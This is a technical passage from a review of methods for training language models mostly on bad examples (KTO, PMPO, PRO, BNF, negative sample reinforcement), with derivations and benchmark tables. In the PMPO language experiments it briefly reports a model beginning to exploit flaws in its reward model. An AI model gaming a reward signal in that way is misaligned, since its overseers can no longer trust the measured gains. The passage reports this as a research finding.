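| Log-sigmoid | $-\log\sigma(\beta(z_0 - \ell))$ | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| No sigmoid | $\ell - z_0$ | 42.0 | 6.1 |

On undesirable responses, the log-sigmoid version of KTO is NPO with a reference point added, and the version without a sigmoid is gradient ascent. Standard KTO did better than both, and the version without a sigmoid nearly failed on BIG-Bench Hard. But each change also altered the loss on desirable responses, so we can't tell from the scores which half of the loss caused the difference.

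The version with a fixed reference point also appears under another name. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, proposed a loss for preference pairs called APO-zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(\beta \ell_w) + \sigma(\beta \ell_l)$$

Here $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. *KTO Trainer*, a documentation page for Hugging Face's open-source TRL library, lists a version of APO-zero for single labeled responses, "apo_zero_unpaired", which does not estimate the KL divergence. With only bad labels, this loss is identical to KTO with $z_0$ at zero. If KTO's estimate of the KL divergence stays at zero anyway, the two settings produce the same updates, and APO-zero saves some computation.

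D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with APO-zero and with a paired version of KTO on four preference datasets. They measured the average change in score over 18 checkpoints on two editions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. APO-zero did better in seven of the eight comparisons, so removing the reference point did not lower performance as it had for Ethayarajh and colleagues. Every dataset included preferred responses, and the researchers did not test unpaired KTO.

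Their other loss, APO-down, comes closer to negative-only training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma(\beta \ell_w) - \sigma(\beta(\ell_w - \ell_l))$$

In the first update, the two terms of the APO-down loss cancel for the preferred response, so the loss pushes down only the rejected one. As the gap between the two responses grows, the loss pushes the preferred response down as well. In one dataset, models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written about 80 percent of the preferred responses. Training on it with APO-down raised the two average scores by 0.6 and 3.5 points, while APO-zero lowered the first by 2.0 and raised the second by 1.3. In another dataset, GPT-4 Turbo had created the preferred responses by improving the model's own answers, and APO-down lowered the scores by 5.2 and 3.6 points.

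Lowering the probability of nearly every response in a dataset can thus help a model whose outputs are already better than the data. APO-down still requires labels showing which response is preferred, because it lowers that response's probability less than the other's.

### How few good examples has KTO needed?

Ethayarajh and colleagues used KTO to match DPO on Llama-7B with only a tenth of the desirable examples, but they set $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 and $\lambda_U$ to 1. The remaining good examples therefore carried a third more total weight than all the bad ones. The result shows that KTO can work with few good examples, but not that it can work when those examples have little total weight.

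Other runs varied the weights on balanced data. Lowering $\lambda_D$ from 1 to 0.5 reduced BIG-Bench Hard accuracy from 52.6 to 30.5 and GSM8K accuracy from 53.5 to 47.0. Raising it from 1 to 2 reduced them to 45.3 and 43.0. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving bad examples more weight in tasks such as preventing toxicity, but they did not test this. They trained on the desirable half alone, with results similar to ordinary fine-tuning, but did not train on the undesirable half alone.

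In *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, Guo, Li and Chen (2025) tested a more extreme imbalance. They removed 99 percent of the desirable responses from Anthropic's HH dataset and trained Pythia-6.9B with KTO, multiplying the loss on the remaining desirable responses by about 100. The model produced many repeated and meaningless tokens. Judged by DeepSeek-V3, it won only 22.6 percent of comparisons with the dataset's preferred responses. Removing 99 percent of the undesirable responses instead gave a win rate of 48.3 percent.

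The two labels had equal total weight in both runs, so weighting alone doesn't explain the difference. A model seems to learn much better from many good examples and a few heavily weighted bad ones than from the reverse.

The desirable examples may be part of the problem. Guo and colleagues saw KTO's win rate fall by 6.6 percentage points even on the full dataset, while average response length grew from 114 to 236. They suggest that updates on other examples had made some good responses much less likely before training reached them. KTO's updates shrink for such responses too, so they could hardly raise the responses' likelihood again.

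Hugging Face reports that some users have successfully trained with only rejected responses, and advises a conservative learning rate for such runs. It gives no results and does not explain what counted as success. Ethayarajh and colleagues find that too high a learning rate lowers the log-ratios of good and bad responses alike. Someone training only on bad responses would miss this warning sign, because they would expect every log-ratio in the data to fall.

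Scores from the usual KTO baseline in unlearning don't isolate the effect of undesirable labels. A forget set contains only text to suppress, but the baseline adds answers such as "I don't know" as desirable examples, so it also teaches the model a specific reply.

### A loss that pushes hardest at the start

In *As Simple as Fine-Tuning*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) also train on single responses labeled good or bad. Their bidirectional negative feedback (BNF) loss works on individual tokens and needs no $\beta$ or reference point. "Negative feedback" here has its engineering meaning, in which a change weakens its own cause.

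Let $p$ be the policy's probability for the token that appears in the response, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model's. BNF builds a target distribution that gives this token

$$f = \min\left(\frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}},\, 1\right)$$

and divides the rest among the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. The loss is the cross-entropy with this target, divided by the length of the response, and its sign is reversed for a bad response. The target stays fixed during each update. The loss then moves the logits in the same direction as gradient ascent, multiplied by

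$$\frac{f-p}{1-p}$$

as well as by one over the length. Before training, $p$ equals $p_{\text{ref}}$, so $f$ is one and the multiplier is one. Once the token has become less likely, the multiplier equals

$$\frac{p/(1-p)}{p_{\text{ref}}/(1-p_{\text{ref}})}$$

The numerator is the multiplier for the unlikelihood loss. So on bad tokens whose probability has fallen, BNF is the unlikelihood loss with a constant weight that differs for each token. This weight makes every token start with the full push of gradient ascent.

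This protects the model from repeated pushes on a suppressed token, but not from the first push. In the four-token example, BNF's first update on D causes as much squeezing as gradient ascent. By the second update, the multiplier has fallen to 0.24. If a bad token becomes more likely than it was under the reference model, the multiplier stays at one. The gradient still shrinks, as Mao and colleagues say, but no faster than under gradient ascent.

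To test BNF without preference pairs, Mao and colleagues randomly hid one response from every pair in a dataset and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rest. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of user requests, rose from 36.1 to 48.4 percent, while training on complete pairs raised it to 52.1 percent. GSM8K accuracy rose from 78.5 to 80.1 percent, but fell to 77.0 percent with complete pairs. The data still contained both good and bad responses because the hiding was random. The loss can be used with bad responses alone, but the main experiments did not test this.

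### An incomplete regularizer

Guo and colleagues approach the problem through likelihood displacement in DPO. They show that DPO's loss, averaged over all possible pairs, has the same gradient as

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[s(y)\log \pi_\theta(y)\right] + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\mathcal{B}(\tfrac12)\,\|\,\mathcal{B}(\sigma(\beta(\ell_1-\ell_2)))\right)\right]$$

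The score $s(y)$ is the probability that people prefer $y$ to another response, minus one half. $\mathcal{B}$ denotes a coin toss with the given probability of heads. The term with the scores raises the probability of good responses and lowers that of bad ones. The KL term is a regularizer that does not depend on the labels and is smallest when the responses in a pair have equal log-ratios.

If the regularizer covered all possible responses, it would reach zero only when the policy matched the reference model. In practice, DPO calculates it only for the two responses in each labeled pair. The log-ratios of both responses can therefore fall by the same amount without changing the regularizer. Guo and colleagues identify this as the underlying cause of the displacement.

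Their method, PRO, restores the missing comparisons by treating all unlabeled responses as one large response. This combined response has almost all the probability, so they set its log-ratio to zero. For one bad response with a label of $-\tfrac12$, their general formula then gives

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\ell + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\mathcal{B}(\tfrac12)\,\|\,\mathcal{B}(\sigma(\beta\ell))\right)$$

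up to a constant, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the regularizer. The derivative with respect to the log-ratio is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\left[1 - \alpha\,(1 - 2\sigma(\beta\ell))\right]$$

If $\alpha$ is greater than one, the derivative reaches zero at a finite log-ratio, which doesn't happen with gradient ascent, NPO or KTO. With $\alpha = 2.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, it reaches zero at −8.5, when the response has about 1/4,800 of its original probability. If the response becomes any less likely, the loss pushes its probability back up.

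The regularizer limits how far a bad response's probability falls, but it hardly affects where that probability goes, because it constrains only the total probability of the unlabeled responses, which is close to one before and after training. Guo and colleagues accept this limitation in exchange for an efficient approximation, and argue that most unlabeled responses start out extremely unlikely. But squeezing moves probability toward the responses that are already likely. Limiting their rise requires a penalty on the whole distribution, such as PMPO's forward KL.

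With $\alpha = 2.5$, PRO did even worse than KTO on the data with 1 percent of the desirable responses. Its win rate was 5.6 percent, and the model again produced repeated and meaningless tokens. Increasing $\beta$ tenfold or a hundredfold did not solve the problem, but increasing $\alpha$ did. The win rate rose to 35.2 percent with $\alpha = 10$ and 57.2 percent with $\alpha = 17.5$, then fell to 52.0 percent with $\alpha = 25$. With the full dataset, it had been 53.4 percent. Guo and colleagues explain that $\alpha$ sets the regularizer's maximum strength, while $\beta$ only changes how quickly it reaches that maximum.

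This is good evidence that a strong regularizer can prevent degeneration when nearly all the examples are bad. But as in the KTO runs, the few good examples carried as much total weight as the bad ones. PRO's formal definition would not work without them, because it subtracts the average label from each label, which makes every score zero if all the labels are bad. The practical version uses the original labels, so it could still push bad responses down, but the imbalance experiments always included at least 1 percent good examples.

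## How strong must the pull toward the reference model be?

The forward KL term in PMPO (Abdolmaleki et al.) penalizes changes to the whole distribution, unlike PRO's regularizer. The derivation of PMPO shows why learning from negatives needs such a term and implies a minimum weight for it. Below that weight, the objective has no optimum, and training can keep lowering a bad output's probability indefinitely, as gradient ascent does.

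### Rewriting "good" as "not bad"

Suppose every response to a prompt either succeeds or fails, and let $p(S \mid y)$ be the probability that response $y$ succeeds. The goal is a policy with the highest overall chance of success. PMPO uses expectation-maximization, which begins by working out how the reference model's responses would be distributed if only the successes remained. By Bayes' rule, that distribution is

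$$q(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p(S \mid y)}{1 - Z_F}$$

where $Z_F$ is the share of the reference model's responses that fail. The policy then learns to imitate $q$ by maximizing $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[\log \pi_\theta(y)]$. Up to a constant, this quantity is a lower bound on the logarithm of the success probability, and the bound is exact when the policy equals the reference model. A policy that raises the bound therefore succeeds more often than the reference model did.

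A trainer with good examples can sample from $q$ by keeping the successes. Ordinary likelihood training on those samples has a best solution, $\pi_\theta = q$, so it needs no KL term.

A trainer with only bad examples can replace $p(S \mid y)$ with one minus the probability of failure. Let $\nu$ be the distribution of the reference model's failures. The objective becomes

$$\frac{1}{1-Z_F}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log \pi_\theta(y)] - Z_F\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \nu}[\log \pi_\theta(y)]\Big)$$

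The first expectation tells the policy to imitate everything the reference model produces, and the other subtracts the failures. Imitating the reference model is the same as minimizing the forward KL, so for a single prompt we can rescale the objective to

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \nu}[\log \pi_\theta(y)] - \frac{1}{Z_F}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The left-hand term is gradient ascent on the bad outputs. The KL term and its direction follow from the algebra. Abdolmaleki and colleagues then replace $1/Z_F$, which differs from prompt to prompt, with a single constant $\beta$ that the trainer has to tune.

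### A minimum weight

Take a reference model with three possible outputs, whose probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and suppose the third is bad. Leaving out constants, the objective is

$$0.5\beta \log \pi_1 + 0.3\beta \log \pi_2 + (0.2\beta - 1)\log \pi_3$$

If $\beta$ is below 5, the last coefficient is negative, and the objective grows without limit as $\pi_3$ approaches zero. With $\beta = 4$, for example, the logit of the bad output never stops falling, though it falls at a fifth of the speed it would reach under gradient ascent.

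At exactly 5, which is $1/0.2$, the last term is zero. The optimum is 0.625, 0.375 and 0, which is the reference model with the bad output removed and the rest rescaled. At 10, the pull is stronger and the optimum is about 0.556, 0.333 and 0.111, so the bad output keeps more than half of its original probability.

The same calculation works for any set of outputs. If $\nu(y)$ is the frequency of output $y$ among the negatives, the optimum is

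$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - \nu(y)}{\beta - 1}, \qquad \text{provided that} \quad \beta \geq \max_y \frac{\nu(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

and $\beta$ is greater than one. This condition follows from PMPO's stated objective. Abdolmaleki and colleagues don't state it in this form. They advise setting $\beta$ high enough to remove only the bad samples and retain the good ones, and they give a simpler lower limit for their language experiments.

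The formula multiplies the probability of every output that never appears among the negatives by $\beta/(\beta-1)$. Their relative proportions stay the same, so there is no squeezing at the optimum. Squeezing can still occur during training, because the policy starts out equal to the reference model, where the KL term has no gradient, and the first update is therefore plain gradient ascent.

A drawback of keeping the proportions is that unlabeled bad outputs also become more likely. If the second output is an unlabeled paraphrase of the third, its probability rises from 0.3 to 0.375.

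The method also helps little when nearly every attempt fails, although that case was one of the motives for it. Suppose the reference model succeeds once in a thousand tries. With $\beta = 2$, the optimal policy succeeds twice in a thousand. Lowering $\beta$ to 1.01 would raise the success rate to 10 percent, but the objective has no optimum if $\beta$ falls below about 1.001, so the trainer would be working very close to that limit. If every response fails, the optimum is the reference model itself.

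### Rare negatives and shrinking ones

The ratio in the condition is an output's frequency among the negatives divided by its probability under the reference model. For negatives sampled from the reference model, the ratio is never more than $1/Z_F$. For off-policy negatives, it has no such limit. If a response makes up a thousandth of the dataset and has a reference probability of $10^{-30}$, the required weight is $10^{27}$.

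Even one improbable negative can make training nearly ineffective against all the others. Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1999 and 0.0001, and the negatives are the last two outputs in equal numbers. The third output needs a weight of only about 2.5, but the fourth needs 5,000. At a weight of 5,000, the optimal probability of the third output is 0.1998, so training has almost no effect on the bad output that the model produces far more often. A trainer who can't keep such negatives out of the data would do better to weaken the push on them, as the unlikelihood loss does.

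A constant weight can also become too small during training. In several experiments, Abdolmaleki and colleagues regularly replaced the reference model with the current policy. If we do that in the three-output example with $\beta = 10$, the bad output's probability falls from 0.2 to 1/9 in the first round and to 1/81 in the second, so the third round would need a weight of at least 81.

For on-policy data, a simple remedy is to average the penalty over all the samples for a prompt, not only the bad ones. This restores the factor $Z_F$ from the derivation, and a KL weight of one is then enough for every prompt. With a fixed collection of bad responses, however, we don't know how many acceptable ones the model would have produced alongside them.

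For language models, the way the trainer calculates the KL matters too. It can't sum over all possible responses, so PMPO samples a response from the reference model and, at each position, computes the exact KL between the two next-token distributions over the whole vocabulary. An estimate that used only the sampled tokens would take less computation, but it would not keep the probabilities of the other tokens close to the reference model's. Abdolmaleki and colleagues list as a limitation that learning from negatives requires either the exact per-token calculation or many samples from the reference model.

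The per-token version has its own minimum weight. If a trainer repeatedly penalizes one response and applies the KL along that same response, each token needs a weight of at least one divided by its reference probability, so a token with a reference probability of 0.01 needs a weight of at least 100. A much smaller weight may still work when the model sees each response only once, because the updates average out over many similar contexts. The smaller weight is riskier when training on a small dataset for many epochs.

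### Training on rejected samples only

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested PMPO with accepted samples only ($\beta = 0$), rejected samples only ($\beta = 2.0$), and both ($\beta = 0.5$). They used these values except when they were varying $\beta$.

The simplest test used three standard mathematical functions (Rosenbrock, Sphere and Schwefel) whose best value is zero. In each round the policy proposed four points, and the two worst counted as rejected. The policy that learned only from rejected points still optimized the functions, as did the other two versions.

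The next experiment used simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, with tasks such as making a humanoid stand, walk and run. For each state the policy proposed four actions, and a second network, trained alongside it to predict future reward, picked out the worse two. The version with only rejected actions performed well. The researchers also varied the KL weight over 0, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0:

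| Training samples | Effect of the KL weight |
|---|---|
| Rejected only | Needs a weight above 1.0; without the KL term, performance can quickly collapse |
| Accepted only | Hardly any effect |
| Both | Learns over a wider range, but needs more than 0.5 for the best results on all tasks |

These values fit the derivation fairly well. Half of the samples are always rejected, so $1/Z_F$ is 2, the weight the researchers used by default. A weight below one can never be enough, because the output probabilities among the negatives and under the reference model both add up to one, so some output must be at least as common among the negatives as under the reference model. Weights between one and two can be enough when the labels are noisy, as they were here, because whether an action landed in the worse half depended on the other three. The regular updates of the reference model may also have helped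 by giving outputs less time to drift.

For language, the researchers trained the small pre-trained model Gemma 2B on 500,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The model wrote four responses to each prompt, and a reward model trained on human preferences ranked them. Training on only the worse two raised the reward, as long as the KL weight $\beta$ was large enough. The researchers give the condition as $\beta > 1 - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on accepted samples, so $\beta$ must exceed one when there are no accepted samples. Training on both kinds of sample raised the reward faster, but the model also began exploiting flaws in the reward model soonest, and its answers then got worse according to GPT-4.

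In all these experiments, "rejected" meant that a response was in the worse half of the model's samples. Such labels were dangerous in the earlier refusal experiment, where most of the rejected responses were themselves refusals. They are safer here because the negatives come from the reference model and the KL term preserves whatever the labels don't remove. Removing the worse half of the samples leaves the better half, so the bad examples provide nearly the same training signal as good ones would. The experiments confirm that the derivation works, but they are an easy test of what bad examples can do alone.

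In one robotics experiment, a simulated arm had to stack colored blocks using camera images. The dataset was fixed and held 140,000 episodes from an earlier training run. A value function trained on all of them labeled the steps in the first 40,000 episodes as accepted or rejected. The researchers didn't have the probabilities of the policies that produced the data, so they estimated the KL term by imitating all 140,000 episodes.

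| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitate all episodes | 24 |
| Imitate accepted steps only | 27 |
| Imitate all episodes, plus extra weight on accepted steps | 26 |
| Imitate all episodes, minus rejected steps | 77 |
| All three terms | 93 |

Subtracting the rejected steps more than tripled the reward. But the data also contained good behavior, which the policy learned by imitation. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that they built the dataset to make the effect strong. They also didn't test deleting the rejected steps and imitating the rest, which would have been a useful comparison. At the minimum KL weight, the penalty on a rejected step exactly cancels its imitation, so subtracting the rejected steps would be identical to deleting them.

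### Is the anchor just discarding the negatives?

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) turn this point into an objection in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, multiplies the gradient of each response's log-likelihood by its reward minus a constant called the baseline. On fresh samples from the current policy, the baseline doesn't change the average gradient. They show that on older samples, lowering the baseline by some amount adds a forward KL pull of that strength toward the policy that generated the samples. To guarantee stability, the baseline generally has to be as low as the worst reward. The worst responses then have a weight of zero, and the algorithm learns only from the others.

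If bad responses have a reward of −1 and all others have zero, this threshold is the same as PMPO's. The objection is algebraically correct, but the labels are still useful in negative-only training. They determine what the policy leaves out when it imitates the reference model, and a stable objective of this form can't do more than that.

Their own algorithm, TOPR, needs no KL term. It multiplies the update for a bad response by the response's current probability divided by its original one, capped at one. The push against the response therefore shrinks toward zero as the response becomes less likely, much as it does under the direct penalty. They prove that the objective is bounded if this multiplier can fall to zero, and that any positive minimum makes it unbounded as long as some rewards are negative. When they trained Llama 3 8B on grade-school math problems, the model trained with plain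 REINFORCE improved at first and then began producing mostly degenerate text, while the one trained with TOPR kept improving.

TOPR also trained on correct answers, so it isn't a negative-only method, but it gives some evidence about pulling too hard. The researchers varied the baseline to change the effective share of correct answers from 1 to 100 percent, and test accuracy peaked at about 10 to 20 percent. Above 50 percent, where the low baseline also pulled the model toward its old behavior, accuracy fell markedly.

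### What other anchors protect

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) suggests making REINFORCE safer on old data by limiting the size of the policy update or reweighting the samples. TOPR reweights the samples. Anchors limit the update, and different anchors resist different changes. The table uses the earlier three-output example. The gradient ascent row uses a step size of 1, and the other rows show the optimum.

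| Training | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 (bad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Gradient ascent, one step | 0.625 | 0.307 | 0.068 |
| Gradient ascent, three steps | 0.814 | 0.183 | 0.003 |
| Gradient ascent with forward KL, weight 5 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent with forward KL, weight 10 | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| Gradient ascent with reverse KL, any weight | no optimum | no optimum | no optimum |
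| Direct penalty with reverse KL, weight 0.2 | 0.624 | 0.374 | 0.002 |

**Reverse KL** penalizes dropping an output only slightly. The penalty for removing the third output is 0.22, but the gradient ascent term improves without limit as that output's probability approaches zero, so no weight on the reverse KL is large enough to prevent the removal.

Reverse KL works well with the direct penalty, which can gain at most one. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, show that adding reverse KL to the usual expected-reward objective gives a single optimum, in which every response the reference model could produce keeps some probability. But the version they recommend for old data subtracts the average score of the sampled responses as a baseline, so the first update is zero if all the responses to a prompt failed equally.

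Dreamer 4, an agent described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), nevertheless combines PMPO with reverse KL. It learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft without ever playing it, by practicing inside a learned simulation of the game. Its training objective gave good and bad actions equal weight and used a KL weight of 0.3, with a frozen copy of the policy as the reference. By the argument above, this objective has no optimum on a fixed set of actions that includes bad ones. But the agent generated its own actions as it trained, so once a bad action became rare, it was seldom sampled and penalized again. Le Roux and colleagues give the same reason for the stability of REINFORCE on fresh samples.

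**A likelihood term** protects the outputs it is applied to. Adding one for the first output in the example would raise that output's probability, but the penalty on the third could still grow without limit, and nothing would protect the second. This is consistent with the TOFU results, where gradient ascent collapsed even with a likelihood term on retained data. The term works better when it covers a wide range of ordinary text and is paired with a penalty that fades, as in unlikelihood training. D2O's instructed self-samples supply such text when nobody has written it.

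**Early stopping** limits good and bad changes equally. After one step of gradient ascent, the first output has about the probability it should have, but the bad output still has a probability of 0.068. Two steps later, the bad output has almost disappeared, but the second output has lost more than a third of its original probability. No stopping point produces the same result as the forward KL.

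### How much weight for retained data?

A retain loss applies to prompts other than those with bad outputs. It protects what the model knows about other subjects without constraining its answers to questions about the facts it should forget. That suits unlearning, because a forward KL on those questions would preserve the reference model's paraphrases of those facts.

Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 5 while using NPO to forget 20 of TOFU's invented authors. Utility rose steadily with the weight. To their surprise, forget quality also rose until the weight reached 2, then began to fall. The retain loss can therefore improve forgetting as well as utility. They conjecture that it preserves sentence structure and answer templates while NPO removes the particular facts, so the combination resembles a retrained model. Forget quality measures this resemblance.

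They suggest that the later decline comes from NPO's shrinking share of the total loss. AdamW is insensitive to the overall scale of the loss, so raising the retain weight mostly changes the balance between the NPO and retain terms, which supports this explanation.

The best weight also depends on the task. The retain loss mattered more when the researchers tried to forget more of the data, and their successful runs used a weight of 5 to forget 50 percent of the authors and 12 to forget 90 percent. They describe these weights as tuned but don't report a full sweep for either task, so a smaller or larger weight might have done as well.

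Zhang and colleagues also measured the forward KL on the forget set without using it as a penalty. It grew explosively under gradient ascent, with or without a retain loss. Under NPO it grew much more slowly and leveled off at a moderate value. In their small classification experiment, methods did worse when this divergence was very large or very small. They therefore advise against maximizing it, which an unlearning method from 2023 had done. Keeping it near zero is also a mistake, because a model that has forgotten something has to answer questions about it differently than before.

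## Why does penalizing only wrong answers improve mathematical reasoning?

The best-known success of negative-only training comes from mathematics. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models only on their own wrong answers to math problems. The models then solved more problems, and they did better when no KL penalty pulled them toward a reference model.

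### One reward, split in two

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several answers to each problem and a program checks the final results. A correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, and every token in an answer gets the same reward. Maximizing the expected reward means minimizing

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{y\ \text{wrong}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

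Zhu and colleagues call training on only the left-hand term positive sample reinforcement (PSR) and training on only the right-hand term negative sample reinforcement (NSR). NSR is the direct penalty summed over all wrong answers.

When computed exactly, maximizing the probability of a correct answer is the same objective as minimizing the probability of a wrong one, because the two probabilities sum to one. Positive-only and negative-only training therefore have the same average gradient on fresh samples, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't change the average gradient in REINFORCE. The checker grades every sample, so any answer it doesn't penalize must be correct. With a fixed collection of harmful responses, a response outside the collection may still be harmful.

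Positive-only and negative-only training differ in how a single sample changes the logits. In the earlier four-token example, suppose that A (probability 0.60) and B (0.25) both lead to correct answers, while C and D lead to wrong ones. Per unit of step size, positive-only training raises B's logit by 0.75 when the model samples B and lowers it by 0.25 when the model samples A. Negative-only training raises it by 0.25 when the model samples C or D. On average, both methods raise B's logit by 0.0375 per sample. But negative-only training never lowers the logit of one correct option because the model happened to sample another. Under positive-only training, a run of A's can suppress B, and the model then samples B less often and has fewer chances to restore it.

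Actual training departs from this equality, because it uses few samples, makes several updates per batch and adjusts for the length of answers.

### More tries, more correct answers

To measure diversity as well as accuracy, Zhu and colleagues used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. They sampled $n$ answers to each problem, counted the $c$ correct ones and averaged

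$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

over the problems. The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ are all wrong. A model that answers a problem correctly 5 percent of the time has a pass@1 of 5 percent on it, but a pass@64 of about 96 percent.

They trained the math-specialized Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the general-purpose Qwen3-4B on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, sampling eight answers per problem. They compared PSR and NSR with PPO and with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer against the others for the same problem. They tested the models on MATH's test problems and two high school contests, AIME 2025 and AMC23. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

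| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME, pass@1 | AIME, pass@256 | AMC, pass@1 | AMC, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PSR | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| NSR | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

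Negative-only training (NSR) came within two points of the best pass@1 on every test. Positive-only training also raised pass@1, but on MATH it fell behind the untrained model from four attempts onward. At 256 attempts, NSR matched the untrained model on MATH and AMC23 and beat it on AIME 2025 by 6.6 points, or two problems out of 30. NSR thus made the model more likely to find solutions it could already reach with enough attempts. Zhu and colleagues likewise describe it as refining the model's existing knowledge.

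The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length, turned off. On MATH, NSR reached 94.0 pass@1 and 98.0 pass@64, and GRPO reached 93.9 and 98.2. The thinking mode scores 94.5 and 97.8 without any new training, so both methods largely recovered an ability that Qwen's developers had already built in. Positive-only training did not recover it and made pass@k considerably worse on MATH and AMC23.

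On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability, stayed close to the untrained model's level under NSR, fell quickly under PSR, and ended in between under PPO and GRPO. Positive-only training can fail much more severely in small models. In *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026), it reduced a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to minimal outputs within 20 steps.

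Zhu and colleagues then restored some of the positive signal with Weighted-REINFORCE, which keeps the full penalty on wrong answers and multiplies the reward for correct ones by 0.1. On MATH, it matched PPO's pass@1 and had the best or joint-best score up to 64 attempts. On AIME 2025, it was best or joint best at every number of attempts tested except one. Its biggest advantage may be stability, because NSR's performance declined noticeably after hundreds of gradient steps and Weighted-REINFORCE's did not.

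### Why the penalties did little damage

The model being trained generated each wrong answer, so the penalties fell mostly on likely tokens, which spreads probability instead of squeezing it. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing the penalty on selected tokens. Heavier penalties on the likeliest tokens in wrong answers raised entropy, while heavier penalties on the least likely ones lowered it through the squeezing effect.

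Sampling fresh answers from the model during training also means that a mistake is penalized less as it becomes rarer, as in Dreamer 4. Tokens the model is nearly certain of, such as routine grammar, barely change because the size of their update is proportional to one minus their probability.

Clipping also limits suppression, because updates from a batch stop pushing a token's probability down once it has fallen more than 20 percent since sampling. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) reports that when this limit was relaxed on old samples, training improved strongly at first but eventually collapsed, as updates kept suppressing answers that were already unlikely under the current model.

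Penalizing only wrong answers works mainly because the model could already solve many of the problems. Suppose training halves the probability of every wrong answer and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. The untrained model's success rates of 63.2 percent on MATH and 6.1 percent on AIME 2025 would rise to 77 and 11.5 percent. NSR actually raised them to 75.7 and 10.0 percent. As in the PMPO example, the same change would hardly help a model that almost always fails. The calculation is crude because it treats a whole test as one problem, but it explains why the method needs a capable starting model.

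### Correct steps inside wrong answers

A long solution can be wrong because of one slip, and RLVR penalizes all of it. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, studied the consequences under GRPO. GRPO subtracts the average reward for a problem from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a share $p$ of the answers is correct, the weights are

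$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} \ \text{ for a correct answer}, \qquad -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} \ \text{ for a wrong one}$$

GRPO gives a wrong answer a weight of −2.65 when seven of the eight answers are correct, but only −0.38 when one is correct. When all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem under GRPO. NSR penalizes every wrong answer equally, so it puts more weight on hard problems, and the model learns even from those with no correct answers. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how much this difference contributed to their results.

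Deng and colleagues took a set of questions and, for each one, made a single GRPO update to the original model and measured how the log-likelihood of that question's correct answers changed. In three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, the likelihood of some correct answers barely rose and that of others fell, which the researchers call lazy likelihood displacement. When they removed the penalties on wrong answers, the likelihood of most of the affected answers rose much more.

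The smallest gains occurred where the wrong answers were nearly correct, or were correct but in the wrong format. For example, one wrong answer to a question about the number of odd primes below 30 listed the primes correctly, but lost 29 at a later step and counted eight instead of nine. Penalizing that answer also penalizes the list of primes, which the correct answers contain too. Deng and colleagues extended the theory of Razin and colleagues to GRPO and found the same warning sign, which is that correct and wrong answers have similar hidden embeddings. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), a follow-up on search agents, adds that wrong answers with low probability do more harm, as expected from the squeezing effect.

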